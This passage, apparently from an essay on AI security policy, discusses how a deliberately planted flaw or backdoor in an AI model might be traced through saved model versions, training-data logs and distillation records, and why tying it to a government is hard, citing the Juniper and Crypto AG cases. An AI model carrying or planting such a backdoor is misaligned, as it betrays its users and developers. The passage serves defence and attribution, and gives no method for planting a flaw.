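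If the original has the flaw, the next steps require the developer's records. Saved versions of the model would show when the behaviour appeared, and data logs might show where the examples that taught it came from and who approved them. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model wrote any AI-generated training text, which would help trace a flaw that arrived through distillation. Even perfect records might lead only to an employee who says the flaw was a mistake, or to a web page with an anonymous owner.

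Connecting that employee or page to a government requires a witness, a record of a payment, an intercepted message or a written order. Juniper's altered constant did not identify the intruder, and only the intelligence agencies' own histories proved who owned Crypto AG. The AI developer that holds the records may be under the authority of the suspected government, which could order it to withhold them.
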